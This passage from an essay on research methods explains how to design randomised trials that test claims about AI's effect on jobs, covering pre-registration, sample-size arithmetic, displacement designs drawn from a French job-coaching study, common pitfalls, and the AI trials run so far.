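Before the first site starts, the company should name one main outcome and say when it will measure it. If a trial reports six independent outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶). A company could then publicise whichever outcome looked best.

Headcount is the obvious main outcome for a claim about jobs, but it can't show how a change came about. The plan should also list:

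- hires, with outside recruits and internal moves counted separately
- exits, with resignations and dismissals counted separately
- paid hours
- contractors, agency staff and freelancers, in hours or in spending

The first item matters because outside hires and internal moves can change differently. Raymond and Dillon found that outside hires into experienced software engineering roles fell by about 13 percent after a contract review, while internal moves into the same roles did not change.

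An outside custodian, such as an auditor or a university's secure data centre, should hold the lottery list and receive a copy of the payroll records each month. A company that keeps the only copy can redefine a "site" or reclassify contractors once it has seen the results. Participants should also agree in writing, when they join, to let researchers link their records to government data, so that the checker has an independent headcount.

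### How many sites it takes

An arm is one of the groups that a trial compares. With n sites in each arm, the smallest effect that the trial will usually detect is

2.8 × s × √(2/n),

where s is the standard deviation of yearly employment growth across sites. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. If s is 10 percentage points, 200 sites in each arm can detect an effect of 2.8 × 10 × √(2/200) = 2.8 points.

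| Sites in each arm | Smallest effect usually detected |
|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points |
| 50 | 5.6 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points |
| 392 | 2.0 points |
| 1,568 | 1.0 point |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many sites, so an effect of 1 point requires about 1,570 in each arm. Good records from earlier years can reduce that number. If size, region and past growth predict half of the variance in growth, the trial needs half as many sites.

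The two groups of sites needn't be the same size. A company with 400 sites could give AI to 320 at once and make 80 wait. The smallest detectable effect would then be 2.8 × 10 × √(1/320 + 1/80) = 3.5 points, compared with 2.8 for an equal split. For a company in a hurry, this is better than making half the sites wait only six months.

Most single firms are too small for this. The invented firm's gain of 200 jobs was 2 percent of its staff of 10,000. Detecting that would take 784 sites of about 13 people each. At a site that small, one resignation changes headcount by 8 percent, so growth would vary by far more than 10 points and even 784 sites would not be enough.

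A company with 40 sites that reports no job losses from an AI trial has shown only that any loss was probably smaller than about 9 percent. A checker should ask for the margin of error, which is usually wider than the claim suggests. Even a trial across thousands of shops measures only the jobs in those shops. If head office closes a call centre that served all of them, the trial misses the loss because it equally affects the shops with AI and the shops still waiting for it. Smaller companies can pool their sites through a trade body or a public funder, but the result is an average across all the members, which no single company can claim as its own.

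### Varying the share treated

A trial that compares treated sites with waiting ones has the same flaw as the studies of adopting firms if the treated sites take customers from the others. Economists have solved this problem in a different setting. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues tested a French programme in which private agencies coached unemployed graduates under 30 (*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, 2012). The agencies earned their full fee only if a client found a lasting job and was still employed six months later.

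Researchers sorted 235 local areas into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned the five areas to offer coaching to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of their eligible job seekers. They then randomly chose which job seekers would get the offer. The areas with no coaching show what happens to job seekers whose rivals get no help, which an ordinary trial can't measure.

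After eight months, unemployed graduates who had been offered coaching were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those in the same areas who had not. But the graduates without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than graduates in areas with no coaching, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Compared with graduates in areas with no coaching, those offered it gained just 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have seen only the 2.5-point gap and judged the programme a success. By twelve months, even that gap had disappeared.

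Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 graduates who took part, 36 found a long-term job because of the programme, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 others in the same areas missed out on one because of it. The net loss of 12 is too uncertain to take literally, but it is far from the gain of 57 that a comparison within areas would have given.

Coached graduates gained partly at others' expense because coaching changed who got the jobs more than how many there were. Employers had a limited number of posts to fill over those months, so when a coached graduate reached a vacancy sooner, another applicant lost it. If this explanation is right, displacement should be greater where jobs are scarce, and the data are consistent with that. In areas of high unemployment, among graduates who entered the study as the 2008 recession approached, those not offered coaching were 7.7 percentage points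 less likely to have a long-term job. Elsewhere the loss was not statistically significant.

A public funder could copy the design by giving AI vouchers to none of the firms in some towns, half in others and all in the rest. Suppose that, compared with firms in towns without vouchers, voucher firms grow by 4 percent more and the other firms in the half-and-half towns by 3 percent less. A comparison within those towns gives AI credit for 7 points. If the two groups are the same size, the town's true gain is

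0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 percent.

Rivals' losses can be measured only by comparison with towns that have no vouchers. The town is then the unit of comparison, so the study needs many towns. If employment growth varies between towns by 2 points a year, detecting a gain of 0.5 percent takes about 250 towns with vouchers and 250 without.

The French trial also had a weakness. Eligible graduates made up only 19 percent of young job seekers, so raising the share offered coaching from 25 to 75 percent changed the share of all young job seekers with an offer by less than 10 points. Crépon and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether displacement grew with the share treated. A funder can avoid this by varying the share of the whole market that is treated, rather than the share of the volunteers. The design suits trades that compete locally, but not software firms that sell nationwide.

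### What goes wrong, and how to guard against it

Staff at waiting sites may use AI anyway. *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers a fund that paid part of the cost of AI training at smaller firms. In its small survey, about half of the employees chosen for the training already used AI at least once a day. If half the staff at waiting sites use AI and 90 percent do at the treated sites, the trial measures only 40 percent of AI's effect and needs about six times as many sites as a trial comparing full use with none. Blocking chatbots on company computers won't stop staff using them on their phones. The company can guard against misreading the result by measuring use at every site and stating in the plan that the trial estimates the effect of its deployment on top of what staff do on their own.

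The same arithmetic applies when everyone already has access and a company can randomise only encouragement. *The Impact of Generative AI on Employee Performance* describes a trial in which a Chinese education company gives about 500 course counsellors the same AI tool and actively promotes it to a random third. If promotion raised use from 40 to 60 percent, the trial would need 25 times as many people as one comparing full use with none.

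Managers may also move work between sites. If ten jobs move with the work from a waiting branch to a branch with AI, the trial shows a gap of 20 jobs, although the company's total hasn't changed. The company can prevent much of this by drawing lots for groups of branches that share work, and it should log any transfers of staff or orders. In the trial that Bloom and Moore describe, all the employees a customer deals with are in the same arm, so no customer deals with both arms.

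A director who sees good numbers in the fourth month may want the tool everywhere by the sixth. Stopping a trial when the results look good exaggerates the effect, because those results may be partly luck. The plan should set a minimum wait before the remaining sites get the tool, and a public funder can enforce it by holding back the last payment. If some sites still get the tool early, the analyst should count every site in the wave the lottery assigned it to. Otherwise, which sites count as treated will depend partly on which managers pushed hardest, perhaps because they were busiest.

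Changes of this kind also affected the French trial. In July 2008 the labour ministry offered the agencies separate, better-paid work. The agencies almost stopped coaching the trial's new entrants and began enrolling people from its control group in the other scheme. Crépon and colleagues dropped the last three monthly intakes, which they could do cleanly because each intake had a date.

Finally, a company may not publish a result it dislikes. Registering the trial publicly before the lottery lets outsiders notice if the result is missing. Bloom and Moore's trial began in June 2024 but entered the American Economic Association's public registry only in May 2026, and some of its listed outcomes repeat analyses the company had already run. Readers can't tell from the registration whether the company would have invited economists in if the first results had been bad. The company's staff run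 the economists' code and pass on only aggregate results, which protects confidential records. An independent custodian could run the code instead, and a contract could commit the company to publishing the results whatever they are. Sponsors can accept such terms. The French labour ministry paid for the coaching trial, and its research department ran the surveys that showed almost no net benefit.

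### What AI experiments have measured so far

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have randomised access to AI across firms, teams or sites and reported the effect on employment. Most AI trials measure productivity. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found three field experiments on simple tasks, including one with 40 sales agents, and all three reported productivity gains. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes large randomised experiments at an online retail platform that varied only the use of AI. Holding prices and other inputs constant isolates AI's effect on sales, but it means the experiments can't show whether a firm would have changed its staffing.

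Two experiments came closer by randomising information instead of access. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning worked with 515 start-ups and told a random group how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The informed firms found 44 percent more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times the revenue of the others, but their demand for labour did not change. According to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, the start-ups were in a three-month accelerator programme. If the measurements stopped with the programme, extra revenue had little time to lead to hiring. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), employers received information about automation. The share planning to adopt AI rose by 9.4 points, while the effect on posting vacancies was close to zero (interval −0.19 to +0.50 points). Planning to adopt AI is still some way from deploying it, and neither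 result rules out later job effects.

Cost is one reason for the gap. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that the companies willing to randomise teams or offices are mostly large, and proposes trying rollout plans on simulated employees first. A simulation might help a company choose between plans, but it can't measure how many jobs a real deployment creates. Recruitment is another reason. DSIT planned to run its training fund as a randomised trial with 2,000 businesses, but dropped the trial after 553 applied. Only 181 of the 327 successful applicants, or 55 percent, claimed any money. A trial of a tool with the same take-up would need 3.3 times as many firms as one with full take-up. *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation of the Greater London Authority*, by Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha, describes an earlier London trial in shops and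 hospitality that also failed to recruit enough firms for a robust evaluation.

The most relevant trial now running is in Britain. Aristidou (2025), in *AI Adoption*, registered a plan to invite 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms to half-day workshops in December 2025. The researchers then randomly assign firms to get a year's free access to a paid AI tool, the same access plus nine months of consulting, or nothing more. The number of employees is one of the main outcomes, and the researchers will use both the firms' own answers and records from Companies House, the UK's company register. Aristidou last updated the registration the day before the workshops began, and the trial runs until the end of 2027.

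It shows that randomising AI across firms is possible, but it is probably too small to settle a job claim. The plan expects about 200 firms in the control group and 50 in each of the others. If yearly growth at small firms varies by 20 points, comparing all 100 treated firms with the control group can detect an effect of

2.8 × 20 × √(1/200 + 1/100) = 6.9 points.

The control firms have also just attended a workshop on adopting AI and are free to buy the same tools, so the measured difference will be smaller than the effect of using AI.
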